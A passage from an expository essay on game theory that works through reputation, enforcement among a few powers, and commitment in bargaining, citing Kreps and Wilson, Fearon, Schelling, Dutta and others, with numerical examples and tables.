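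An ordinary chain has to be unpredictable in the 18th town. If it always gave way there, a price war would convince the last two rivals that it was tough and keep them out. That is worth 4, so the chain would want to fight. If it always fought, the last two rivals would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway.

An ordinary chain earns 34 from the first 17 towns and, on average, nothing from the last three. If its rivals were sure it was ordinary, it would earn nothing anywhere. Even a very small initial doubt can deter many rivals. In this example, a rival stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain is tough is above 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. Cutting the initial probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 therefore only reduces the number of protected towns from 17 to 11.

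Patience also matters. A price war costs 1 today, and an endless run of towns without entry afterwards is worth 2d/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor. The future gain exceeds the cost only if d is above one third. Kreps and Wilson find that below this level an ordinary chain gives way to the first rival that enters, however many towns remain. This is the same restraint condition as before, with the loss from a fight in place of the gain from overreaching.

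Every town in their model is equally valuable. Suppose instead that the tenth town were 50 times as large as the others, for both the chain and the rival. The chain would lose 50 by fighting there, and the ten towns after it are worth 20 at most, so an ordinary chain would give way. The earlier rivals would then reason backwards from the tenth town as if it were the last. Only the first seven would stay out, and the eighth would enter, even though ten ordinary towns follow the tenth.

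Unlike Rotemberg and Saloner's firms after a boom, the chain can't go back to normal once it gives way in the large town. A tough chain would have fought, so all later rivals will know that this one is ordinary.

Milgrom and Roberts list cases that fit their account. Government inquiries early in the twentieth century found that established shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, though Milgrom and Roberts admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines did this to deter anyone else. Price wars with Maxwell House may also have helped to persuade Procter & Gamble not to bring its Folger's coffee to New York City. A shortage of price wars would not count against the theory. In their model, as the rivals' initial doubt shrinks towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but the chance that a fight would deter the next rival does not shrink to zero.

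More seriously, the answer depends on which doubt the modeller adds. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever enough choice of doubt could produce almost any behaviour, and that game theory offered no way to determine which choice was right.

### What a patient player can count on

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, largely removed this difficulty for games in which one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and can see everything that happened before. The long-lived player's Stackelberg payoff is what it would earn if it could commit to its best action before the others moved. For the chain, that action is to fight, and the payoff is 2 per town. If opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes this action, a patient enough player earns nearly its Stackelberg payoff in every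 equilibrium, whatever other types the opponents consider possible.

In the MIT lecture slides *Lecture 9*, Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof by counting surprises like those that won over the customers in Mailath and Samuelson's example. A rival enters only if it thinks a price war is no more than 50% likely. If the chain then fights, rivals at least double the probability they give to it being a chain that always fights. Nine doublings take that probability from 1 in 1,000 to just over one half, so the chain has to fight at most nine price wars before rivals stay away.

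Whether nine price wars are worth it depends on patience. In the worst case they all come at the start, and the chain's average payoff per town, with later towns discounted, is 3d⁹ − 1:

| Discount factor | Average payoff per town after nine early price wars |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 1.74 |
| 0.999 | 1.97 |

The guarantee therefore holds only if there are enough encounters to convince the doubters and still leave the player a long stretch in which to benefit, and if the player is patient enough for that stretch to dominate its average payoff.

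Even then, the guarantee covers a player's average payoff from the start, not whether the reputation lasts. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for games where opponents see the player's actions only through noise. Once opponents trust the player, one bad signal barely changes their minds, so an ordinary player does better by cheating occasionally, and over time the cheating destroys its reputation. In a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers remember only a limited number of past periods, and the seller gains more from cheating the more they trust it. The seller behaves well until its visible record is spotless, when cheating is most profitable, and then it always cheats. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that such a seller will behave well next.

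### When the encounter can end the game

If a chain had to fight nine price wars and had an even chance of surviving each, it would survive all nine about once in 500 attempts. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games of this kind, in which the players' actions change the chance that the game ends for good.

Luo's long-lived player is as patient as possible and gives every future round equal weight. But it benefits from a round only if it survives that long, so its chance of survival acts as a discount factor. If a contest leaves it with a 20% chance of survival, everything afterwards is worth a fifth of what it would be if survival were certain, however patient the player is.

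He applies the model to a chain store that faces a rival in each of an endless series of towns. In each round, the chain earns 2 if the rival stays out, 1 if it shares the market and nothing if it fights, but it receives the payoff only if it survives the round. If its chance of surviving a round is 95% when nobody enters, a reputation that keeps every rival out is worth 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38.

For this reputation to hold, the chain must be willing to fight a rival that does enter. Luo's enforceability condition compares two products:

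chance of surviving a fight × (today's payoff from fighting + value of continuing with the reputation) ≥ chance of surviving if it shares × (today's payoff from sharing + value of continuing without the reputation).

His main theorem needs the left side to be strictly larger, and for every response that rivals might choose while they are unsure about the chain. Without a reputation, the chain faces a new rival in every town and shares each time. Three sets of odds give very different results:

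| Chance of surviving a fight | Chance of surviving if it shares | Value of fighting | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 19 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 90% | 7.6 | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.01 |

With the odds in the middle row, the chain gives way to entrants, even though it is perfectly patient and a secure reputation would be worth 38. Its rivals know this, so they enter.

Luo also requires rivals who hold the same beliefs about the chain's type to behave in the same way, because the condition isn't enough by itself. Once a chain has shared, everyone knows that it is ordinary. Nothing it does later can change that belief, so under this rule rivals enter in every later town. Luo proves that when both requirements hold, the chain is always ready to fight and no rival ever enters. The chain gets its best possible payoff without first building a reputation, because rivals expect it to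 fight from the first town.

Without the rule about equal beliefs, the same chain can end up with almost nothing. At the odds in the last row, it has a 1% chance of surviving a rival's entry whatever it does. Suppose everyone expects later rivals to stay out regardless of what happens in the first town. Fighting the first rival is then worth 0.01 × 38 = 0.38, and sharing is worth 0.01 × (1 + 38) = 0.39, so the chain prefers to share. The first rival expects this and enters, and the chain almost certainly disappears. The chain's prospects are worth 0.39 instead of 38, with the same payoffs, patience and odds as before.

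Luo calls such equilibria potentially pathological because rivals reward a chain that has just shown itself to be ordinary. He concludes that the chain can also do this badly when fighting gives it a much better chance of survival than sharing. In that case he treats the danger as "sunk", as if the chain chose its action after learning that it had survived. This is hard to accept, because with the odds in the first row, a chain that will keep its reputation either way expects 0.5 × 38 = 19 from fighting and 0.2 × 39 = 7.8 from sharing, so it should fight. The bad outcome is more convincing where the rival's entry creates the danger and the chain's response makes little difference.

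### What elimination does to a reputation for resisting

If giving way would eliminate a player, as with a state that expects to disappear if it surrenders, the threat of elimination makes its resistance more credible because yielding would not save it. If resisting would eliminate the player, a reputation for resisting may be very valuable but impossible to keep. A small state faces this problem when a much stronger one would destroy it for resisting but let it survive as a dependent if it yielded.

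In Luo's second application, people decide each period whether to join a revolt, and the government can punish them if it fails. Joining a successful revolt is worth 1 and joining a failed one is worth −c. Each person observes the government's strength with some error, and that strength varies from period to period. When the error and the variation are both very small, a government that can on average withstand more than 1/(1 + c) of the population revolting at once is very likely to survive, while a weaker one almost certainly falls in the first period. If c is 1, the threshold is 50%, so a government that can withstand 55% of the population very likely stays in power and one that can withstand 45% almost certainly does not. The weaker government can't deter rebels by threatening to punish them later, because it probably won't be in power to do it.

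The results also depend on when a player collects its gains, because a player that can spend them before anyone can remove it has much less reason to protect its reputation. Luo's chain receives today's payoff only if it survives today. Suppose instead that it collected the money before learning its fate, and that its chance of survival was 1% whether it shared or fought. Sharing would then be worth about 1 and fighting about 0.4, so it would share, even under the rule about equal beliefs.

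In all these models, the long-lived player meets challengers who each appear once, and a challenger who removes it gains only the profit from that encounter. A rival in a decisive encounter may instead take over the loser's position and keep it. Suppose that in Kreps and Wilson's example a successful rival gains 0.9 and an unsuccessful one loses 0.1. If rivals again start with a 1 in 10 belief that the chain is tough, the first of the 20 enters, because the chain's reputation would deter it only if there were at least 22 towns. With only one town left, a rival would stay out only if it were more than 90% sure that the chain was tough.

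## Reputation when only two or three powers remain

The chain store faces a line of rivals, each of whom sees how it treated the others, but a great power may have only one or two counterparts that can do it serious harm. In the running example, an actor that overreaches loses 0.5 in each later encounter with someone who remembers. If it deals with one counterpart in every period and the discount factor is 0.95, those losses protect a stake of up to 9.5. If it deals with 100 counterparts in every period and all of them learn of the breach, it loses 50 per period, and the limit rises to 950. A stake of 20 is safe with three counterparts, where the limit is 28.5, but not with two, where it is 19.

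### What the crowd contributes

The threshold rises with the number of counterparts only if more counterparts mean more dealings. If the actor meets just one of the 100 each period, chosen at random, it has no more later encounters than an actor with a single partner, and its threshold is 9.5. Shared memory still keeps the threshold much higher than it would otherwise be. If only the victim remembered the breach, the actor would meet the victim about once in 100 periods, and the threshold would be 0.095.

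If the 100 counterparts merged into one that did all their business, it could withhold 50 per period, and the threshold would stay at 950. The threshold falls to 9.5 if 99 of the 100 disappear instead, or if the actor no longer needs anything from those 99.

People in a large group don't always need to know who cheated in order to keep cooperating. Deb and González-Díaz (2010), in *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two communities whose members meet at random and don't recognise each other. Economists already knew that such strangers can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma through contagion, in which each victim of a betrayal starts betraying others until the betrayals reach the person who began them. Deb and González-Díaz show that strangers can also cooperate in games beyond the prisoner's dilemma, although contagion doesn't work in every game.

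### Direct retaliation between two powers

A single counterpart can still retaliate without having to infer anything about the offender's character. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 worked similarly, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each easily tell whether the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere and could then resume its own.

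This depends on how quickly the victim notices. In Fearon's model, a state that cheats on a deal earns more until the other side detects the cheating, and then both stop cooperating for good. Suppose a state discounts the future at 10% a year, earns nothing from a deal, would lose 5 a year without one, and could earn 2 a year by cheating undetected. By Fearon's formula, it will keep to the deal if the other side would notice cheating within about 12.5 years. If cheating earned 1,000 a year, the other side would have to notice within 18 days.

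Retaliation also fails if the first blow leaves the victim unable to respond. Fearon makes this point about civil wars, where a faction that gains control of the state can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents by breaking a power-sharing agreement once.

Even when both sides survive, threats of retaliation don't guarantee peace. In Yared (2010), *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, an aggressive country repeatedly seeks concessions from another and can go to war to get them. The other country is sometimes unable to make them, but the aggressor can't distinguish this from a refusal. The aggressor must therefore sometimes go to war to keep the concessions coming, even though it may be punishing a country that was unable to make them. After a war, the aggressor may return to peace. Yared finds that this cycle can continue indefinitely only if the countries are patient, war is very damaging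 and concessions are easy to make. Otherwise the countries end up permanently at war.

His example is the tribute that the Barbary States of North Africa demanded from the United States for the safe passage of its ships. The Americans repeatedly failed to pay, partly because Congress resisted, and the two sides fought in 1801–1805 and again in 1815.

### Why a patient opponent may ignore a reputation

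Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee for a patient player depends on each opponent playing only once and therefore giving way as soon as he thinks the player will probably stand firm. An opponent who expects to keep playing may hold out even when he is nearly certain the player will stand firm.

Schmidt's 1992 working paper illustrates this. The first player would like to commit to an action that earns her 10 per round when her partner gives his best response. Yet in one equilibrium he gives the wrong response every twentieth round, so she averages only 9.5. He does this because there is a 10% chance that she is a type who doesn't care which action she takes and will punish him forever if he departs from the pattern.

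The loss can be much larger. *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer, 2005) discusses a game in which each player earns 1 per round if the first plays "up" and the second plays "left", and nothing otherwise. Both players want the same outcome, and the second thinks there is a small chance that the first always plays "up". Yet Cripps and Thomas showed in 1997 that even very patient players may earn almost nothing in this game.

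In their equilibrium, the second player starts with a long run of "right", while the first plays "up" in most rounds and occasionally "down". If the second tried "left" in a round when the first played "down", both players would earn nothing from then on. In the last round of the run, a 5% chance of this is enough to deter him if their discount factor is 0.95, and a 0.1% chance is enough if it is 0.999. Greater patience makes a reputation more valuable, but it also lets an ordinary first player imitate a committed one more closely, so each "up" reveals less and the reputation takes longer to acquire. At those rates of "down", the odds that she is committed take about 14 rounds to double with a discount factor of 0.95, and 693 rounds with 0.999.

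Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, describes this kind of holding out as screening, in which the second player exposes an imitator by making imitation less rewarding. Cripps and colleagues summarise his result as showing that almost any outcome remains possible between equally patient players, except in two cases. In the first, the committed action is the player's best choice whatever the opponent does. The second is a game of strictly conflicting interests, where one player's best outcome leaves the other with the least it can be forced to accept.

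### When reputation still works between two

The chain store's game has strictly conflicting interests. A rival that stays out earns nothing, which is the worst the chain can impose on it, so it risks nothing further by giving way. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, proved that in a broader class of such games, a player who might be a commitment type earns at least her commitment payoff in the limit as she becomes more patient, provided she is patient enough compared with her opponent. In a symmetric contest where either side might be committed, reputation helps a side only if it is sufficiently more patient than the other or sufficiently more likely to be committed.

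Cripps and colleagues found that under strictly conflicting interests, reputation works even between equally patient players if only one side's type is in doubt. The opponent can hold out for only a limited number of rounds, and that limit doesn't grow as the players become more patient. Two powers competing for a prize that only one can hold may well have strictly conflicting interests, but each usually has some doubt about how far the other will go.

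*Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) extends reputation results to many more games by having players move in turn. Suppose the first player in the "up" and "left" game sees her partner's choice before she moves. Once he has played "left", she earns 1 and improves her reputation by playing "up". She would forgo both by punishing him with "down", so he no longer needs to fear it.

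Atakan and Ekmekci show that play becomes a war of attrition if both players might be committed. In one example, each player insists on its favourite of two outcomes, and both earn nothing until one gives in. The loser then gets 1 per round and the winner gets 2. If both start out equally likely to be committed, each expects to do no better by fighting than by giving in immediately, because the payoffs lost while waiting cancel out the advantage of winning.

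### Linking several issues

Two powers usually deal with each other over trade, borders, arms and much else. Either can respond to a breach on one issue by ending cooperation on all of them, so a single counterpart can punish a breach more as a group of states would. Fearon credits the political scientist Robert Keohane with the argument that international institutions make punishment more severe by bundling issues together.

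In 1990, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied this idea for firms that compete in several markets. They found that linking the markets makes no difference if the firms and markets are identical and unit costs don't rise with output. A firm that expects to be punished in every market will cheat in every market at once, so its gains grow along with its losses. In the running example, one issue can protect a stake of up to 9.5, and two can protect a total of up to 19. If each stake is 10, cooperation fails whether or not the issues are linked.

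Linking issues helps when one has protection to spare. If the stakes are 14 and 3, the first is unsafe alone, but the total of 17 is below the combined limit of 19. Protecting a single very large stake takes many other issues. If each of those has an ordinary stake of 1, it has 8.5 to spare, so a stake of 100 requires 11 of them and a stake of 1,000 requires 117.

This assumes the actor would still value cooperation on the other issues after seizing the large stake. If winning also let it dictate trade terms and borders, the other side could no longer punish it by withholding cooperation on them. Linking issues can also do harm when a stake is too large to protect even with every issue linked, because ending all cooperation in response to the breach destroys agreements that would have survived separately.

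### A longer future can delay agreement

A long future helps two states enforce a deal, but Fearon argues that it also makes each of them hold out for better terms before agreeing to one. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one and waits for the other to concede, although both lose by having neither. Once one concedes, they try to sustain the deal by threatening to stop cooperating if either cheats.

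In equilibria where the states may delay, neither knows when the other will concede. If they don't settle immediately, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are the first state's yearly payoffs from the deal it prefers and the deal it likes less, and the second state's payoffs are 1 − x and 1 − y. The states lose c₁ and c₂ respectively per year without a deal, and r is the yearly discount rate, which is lower when states care more about the future.

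Fearon gives an example where x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal, so the better deal is 20% better than the worse one, compared with having none. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. If cheating again earns 2 a year, the model gives these results:

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection time at which either deal can last | Average delay before agreement |
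|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 years | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 12.5 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 125 years | 10 years |

A state that discounts the future less gains more from winning better terms, because it puts more weight on the later years in which it will enjoy them. It also loses less by waiting.

Fearon uses this argument to explain why the early Cold War arms race continued although both sides expected to deal with each other for a long time. In June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, which gave the United States bargaining power it shouldn't give up for little in return. Trade negotiators behaved similarly in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, making the important concessions only just before the US negotiators' authority expired.

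Fearon's model allows only two possible deals. He concedes that if states can offer compromises, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement, although others still allow long delays. He also couldn't test his main prediction systematically, because a government's discount rate is hard to measure, but his broad comparisons fit it. Territorial disputes, whose settlements are meant to last, often continue for decades, while central banks that want to steady a currency briefly tend to agree quickly.

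If a decisive settlement determines who controls something valuable for generations, each side has a strong reason to hold out for better terms. But if the winner no longer needs the loser afterwards, there may be nothing to stop it from breaking those terms. In Fearon's model, states have no reason to bargain seriously if they don't expect either of the two possible deals to be enforceable.

### Concessions as precedents

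A state may also hold out because a concession would weaken its position later. In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, two equally patient players divide a new unit of surplus in every period. Each either stays flexible or incurs a small cost to commit to demanding between half and all of it. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's surplus. If only one commits, the other gets what is left. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached, so a player who gave up everything in that division gets nothing again.

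If today's division doesn't affect later ones, a player who commits always demands everything. Pei finds that when past divisions set precedents, there are equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs demand exactly half in almost every period. They can't do so in every period, because a player who was sure the other would demand half could stay flexible to save the cost of committing, and the other could then demand everything.

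Suppose each player values half the surplus about 71% as much as all of it, committing costs 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.99. By Pei's equations, each player demands half 97.6% of the time, stays flexible 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about 0.015% of the time. One player gets everything only if it demands everything while the other is flexible, which happens about once in 150,000 periods. The precedent this sets is very unlikely to be reversed.

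Fairness is only one possible outcome, since the same game has other equilibria in which the players waste much of the surplus. The result also depends on a similar surplus arriving in every period. If one period's surplus were worth far more than all the later ones together, the precedent would be worth relatively little, and the players would again have no reason to commit to less than everything.

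### Three powers

With three powers, an actor that wrongs one of the others may be punished by both. In the running example, this raises the largest safe stake from 9.5 to 19. But the third power gives up its own dealings with the offender if it joins the punishment, and the offender can pay it to stay out. Suppose the stake is 15. The offender would lose 19 if both others punished it, so it should hold back. If it can pay the third power 5 to keep dealing with it, it loses only 14.5 (9.5 from the wronged power's punishment plus the payment), which is less than the stake.

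The third power has more reason to intervene if it expects to be the next victim. Imagine three powers with strengths of 40, 30 and 20. The stronger side wins any war, and the winners divide the loser's strength equally. If the weakest stays out when the strongest attacks the middle power, the strongest will win, grow to 70 and attack the weakest next. The weakest therefore joins the defence, which gives the defenders a combined strength of 50 against the attacker's 40.

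Two of the powers could instead attack the third together. If the two strongest eliminated the weakest, they would have 50 and 40, and the first could then defeat the second. The middle power can foresee this, so it refuses to take part. The weaker partner in any other pair would also be eliminated next, so it refuses too, and all three powers survive without needing to trust each other.

This protection disappears if two of the three powers can arrange to end up equally strong. If the powers start with 40, 30 and 20, the strongest could take 5 from the weakest and leave the remaining 15 for its partner, so that each ended with 45. If neither could then defeat the other, both would gain from the attack. A coalition also can't help if one power is stronger than the other two combined.

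A third power can also shorten a standoff between the other two. Fearon points out that in talks among several states, if one holds out too long, the rest may make a deal without it. He cites the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the European single market. When talks with Britain stalled, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves.

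### Smaller observers

Even in a world with two great powers, smaller states, companies, allies and voters can see what the great powers do. None of them could deter a great power alone, but their responses add up. If 150 small states each reduce an offender's payoff by 0.02 per period, it loses 3 per period, which can protect a stake of 57. That is six times what the one rival in the running example can protect.

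Fearon describes a milder form of this pressure in trade talks, where delay made it more politically damaging for a state to appear to be causing a breakdown. The pressure can also lead states to make gestures instead of showing restraint. In 1955 the United States proposed "Open Skies", a plan for mutual aerial inspection. According to Fearon, Dulles supported it to deflect allied and public calls for arms control while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well.

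Small states can punish an offender only while it needs something from them and they can withhold it without too much harm to themselves. If they come to depend on the winner of a decisive encounter for trade or protection, breaking off relations may hurt them more than it hurts the winner. An actor that foresees this will give little weight to their disapproval when deciding whether to seize the prize.

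## How commitments work inside a single encounter

Even when no outsider will punish an aggressive demand and no later encounter matters enough to restrain it, each side still needs the other's agreement. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered bargains in which both sides prefer any of a range of deals to no deal, but disagree about which deal to make. Wherever they settle, at least one side would have accepted less, and the other knows it, so the situation doesn't determine where they should stop. Schelling argued that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and that the winner is often whoever can give up the freedom to concede.

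In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather not buy. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, the buyer gets it at that price.

The seller can get around the commitment by finding the third party and offering him a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because the seller can otherwise sell for $16,000 and leave him with nothing. The forfeit also has to be large enough, and here it is, because it exceeds the $4,000 difference between the buyer's limit and what the house is worth to him. If every price were ten times higher, a $5,000 forfeit wouldn't stop the buyer from paying $190,000 for a house worth $200,000 to him.

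Union leaders can bind themselves by persuading their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less than $2. A government can send negotiators with fixed instructions when the legislature won't meet again in time to change them. An army can place troops where they can't retreat. Schelling also discusses pledging one's reputation, the device that a decisive encounter weakens.

### When both sides try to commit

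Suppose the buyer and seller bargain by post, and a letter binds its writer once he signs it. If the buyer's letter insisting on $16,000 crosses in the mail with the seller's letter insisting on $19,000, there is no sale. A letter whose terms depended on the other letter's contents might avoid the clash. Schelling noted that it can help to be out of reach, as long as the other side knows it. Someone who can't receive messages can't learn that his opponent has already committed, so only the opponent's restraint can prevent an impasse.

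*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models this struggle formally. In the model, as summarised in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024), each side first demands a share, then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and then decides whether to back down. If the demands are incompatible and neither side backs down, there is no deal.

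For example, suppose two sides each demand $70 out of $100, and each side's cost of backing down is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $40. A side that backs down alone gets the remaining $30 minus its cost. If both back down, they split the money evenly and each pays its own cost. When both follow the same rule, each backs down only if its cost is below about $13, which happens a third of the time, so they reach an impasse in 44% of cases. If each demands $90, they reach an impasse in 79% of cases, because backing down alone now leaves only $10 before the cost.

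*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) instead assumes that trying to commit has a small cost, c, and that each attempt succeeds with probability q. If q is less than 1, it finds that only one outcome survives when both sides rule out strategies that are always worse than some alternative. Bargaining then ends in conflict with probability q², the chance that both attempts succeed.

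A simplified version shows why moderate demands don't last. Let the prize be worth 1, and suppose two uncommitted sides split it evenly, while a committed side gets its full demand from an uncommitted one. In any pair of demands that add up to 1, one side asks for half or less. If that side didn't try to commit, it would get the same share when its opponent's commitment held and half when that commitment failed, and it would save c. So it stops trying, and its opponent can then demand everything.

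Against an opponent who demands everything, a side that makes no commitment gets half the prize if the opponent's commitment fails and nothing otherwise. If each commitment holds with probability q = 0.8, that is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A side that also demands everything gets the whole prize if only its own commitment holds and half if both fail, which is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, minus the cost of committing. Both sides therefore try to commit, although each would get 0.5 if neither did.

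| Chance that an attempt holds (q) | Chance of impasse (q²) | Each side's expected share before the cost | Cost below which both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Doubt about whether commitments will hold makes an impasse less likely, but it doesn't make either side ask for less. It can even do harm. If commitments never fail, a side that expects its opponent to commit gains nothing by trying to commit too, so it yields and the opponent takes everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen found two such outcomes, one for each winner, and a third in which neither side knows whether the other will commit and the probability of conflict is high (96% in the simplified version if c is 0.01). A small chance that the opponent's commitment will fail gives the side that would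 have yielded a reason to attempt its own.

A higher cost of committing discourages attempts. With q = 0.8, both sides try to commit if the cost is below 8% of the prize. Between 8% and 40%, one side can profit from committing if the other is deterred, so there are stable outcomes in which one demands everything and the other stays uncommitted. Above 40%, neither side tries to commit and they split the prize.

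### Commitments that expire

Much of this conflict comes from commitments that last longer than they are useful. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), two sides take turns making offers. Before each offer, both can commit to a minimum share for that round only, at a small cost that rises with the share. The side making the offer has no reason to commit, because it can offer the responder's minimum and keep the rest. Only the responder commits, so no commitments clash and the two sides agree immediately.

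The terms depend on what happens if the two sides don't agree. With many possible rounds, a discount factor of 0.9 and negligible costs, the responder gets about 53% of the prize. With only one round, and nothing for either side if it fails, the responder gets all of it.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments last longer but lapse at random. The sides begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement only when one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

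People may be less aggressive than these models predict. In Chlaß and Miettinen's (2025) *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, one participant proposed how to divide €12 and another accepted or rejected the proposal. A rejection left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. When only responders could commit to a minimum beforehand, a selfish responder should have insisted on €10, but most demanded about half. When both could commit simultaneously, their demands clustered even more closely around half, and almost every pair reached a deal in later rounds.

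Participants never met the same partner twice, so they weren't protecting a reputation with each other. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the results best. But committing cost nothing in this experiment and never failed, and under those conditions it is also an equilibrium for two selfish players to each demand half. It is also easier to be fair when €12 is at stake than when one's future is.

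### Building a reputation by holding out

A bargainer without any commitment device can still pretend to be someone who never gives in. In 2000, the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled a negotiation in which each side might be a commitment type that always demands the same share. An ordinary side that keeps refusing to concede builds a reputation for being that type, which is useful only within the same negotiation.

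Suppose two countries, North and South, are dividing an oilfield. North demands 60% and South demands 70%. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is a commitment type, and each discounts the future at 10% a month. At any moment, either can accept the share that the other's demand leaves it.

South could accept 40% now, so waiting costs it 4 percentage points a month. If North gives in, South gets 70% instead, a gain of 30 points. South is therefore willing to wait only if North gives in at a rate of at least 4/30, or about 13% a month. North could accept 30%, so waiting costs it 3 points a month. It would also gain 30 points if South gave in, so a rate of 10% a month is enough to keep North waiting. In general, the rate at which side j must concede to keep side i indifferent is

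λⱼ = rᵢ(1 − αⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1),

where α is a side's demand and r is its discount rate.

Each month without a concession makes both sides look more stubborn. North's reputation grows faster, because an ordinary North would have been more likely than an ordinary South to give in by now. At these rates, South would become certain that North was a commitment type after about 35 months, while North would need 46 months to become certain about South. But an ordinary side gives in as soon as it is certain it faces a commitment type, so in equilibrium both sides must become certain at the same time. South closes this gap by conceding at the start with a probability of 68%. If it doesn't concede then, the standoff can last up to 35 months.

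The advantage of the more modest demand grows as commitment types become rarer. If each side has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a commitment type, South concedes immediately with a probability of 90%, and at 1 in a million this rises to 97%. Both sides can foresee this, so they have a reason to moderate their demands from the start. When there are commitment types for nearly every possible demand and all of them are very rare, two equally patient sides each get about half. If South discounted the future twice as fast as North, North would get two thirds.

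This restrains greed without any later encounter, but the evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Wolitzky notes that the model has no haggling and one side suddenly gives in completely, whereas real negotiators often compromise. The result also depends on commitment types being simple. If a side might be the type that refuses every lower offer until a certain date and then accepts anything, its opponent may have good reason to wait. Deadlines also affect when the sides agree. In a later model by Jack Fanning, where the sides are unsure exactly when time will run out, most agreements come at the start or just before the deadline.

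### When backing down is costly

The $90 demands in the earlier example led to more impasses because they left the other side so little to accept. Dutta (2023) built a model around this effect in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. In each round, both sides announce a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each side can stick to its own or accept what the other has left. Accepting carries a cost that rises with the amount conceded. If both sides stick, they make new demands in the next round.

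Suppose a side that concedes one percentage point loses the equivalent of two more points, and each round of delay reduces the value of any deal by 10%. If one side demands 99%, the other can demand 3% instead of 1%. The demands then exceed the prize by 2 points. Giving in would leave the weaker side with 1 − 4 = −3 points, so it won't. The stronger side can accept 97 − 4 = 93 points now or hold out for 99 in the next round, which are worth 89.1 today. It gives in, so a split of 99 to 1 can't last.

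Dutta also considered bargainers who know each other well enough to drop any plan that both would rather replace. They agree immediately. If the first side gets z₁ and the second gets z₂, the possible divisions satisfy

(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × (1 + k₂)/k₁,

where δ is a side's discount factor and k is its cost per point conceded. With equal patience and a cost of 2 for both, each side gets between 40% and 60%. If the first side's cost doubles to 4, its share rises to between 57% and 71%. Being less able to back down makes it stronger, as Schelling said.

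These costs may come from voters who punish a leader for retreating, an employer who would dismiss a negotiator, or a loss of face. They can also depend on how negotiators describe a concession. Dutta cites talks between Canada and the United States about Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise, but they could make concessions in a later round that avoided the sovereignty question.

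Dutta assumes that the penalty for backing down depends on the share conceded, not on how much the negotiator values it. In one of his examples, two equally patient people who face the same very high penalty divide 100 chips. If a chip is worth a dollar to each, they take 50 each. If a chip is worth three dollars to one of them and still a dollar to the other, the first gets only 25 chips and the second gets 75. By this reasoning, a country that sees an encounter as decisive would get a smaller share from a rival that doesn't.

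### What a larger stake changes

If the prize becomes more valuable to both sides but the costs of backing down stay the same, lopsided outcomes become possible. Under Dutta's formula, with a cost of 2 and equal patience, neither side can get more than 60%. The limit rises to 86% if the prize is ten times as valuable and 98% if it is a hundred times as valuable. The costs might rise with the prize's value if voters were angrier about losing something important, but a leader who expected to gain lasting control might stop worrying about voters.

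A fixed cost of committing likewise loses its effect as the prize grows. In the simplified version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, with q = 0.8 and a cost of $10, neither side tries to commit when the prize is worth less than $25, and both try when it is worth more than $125.

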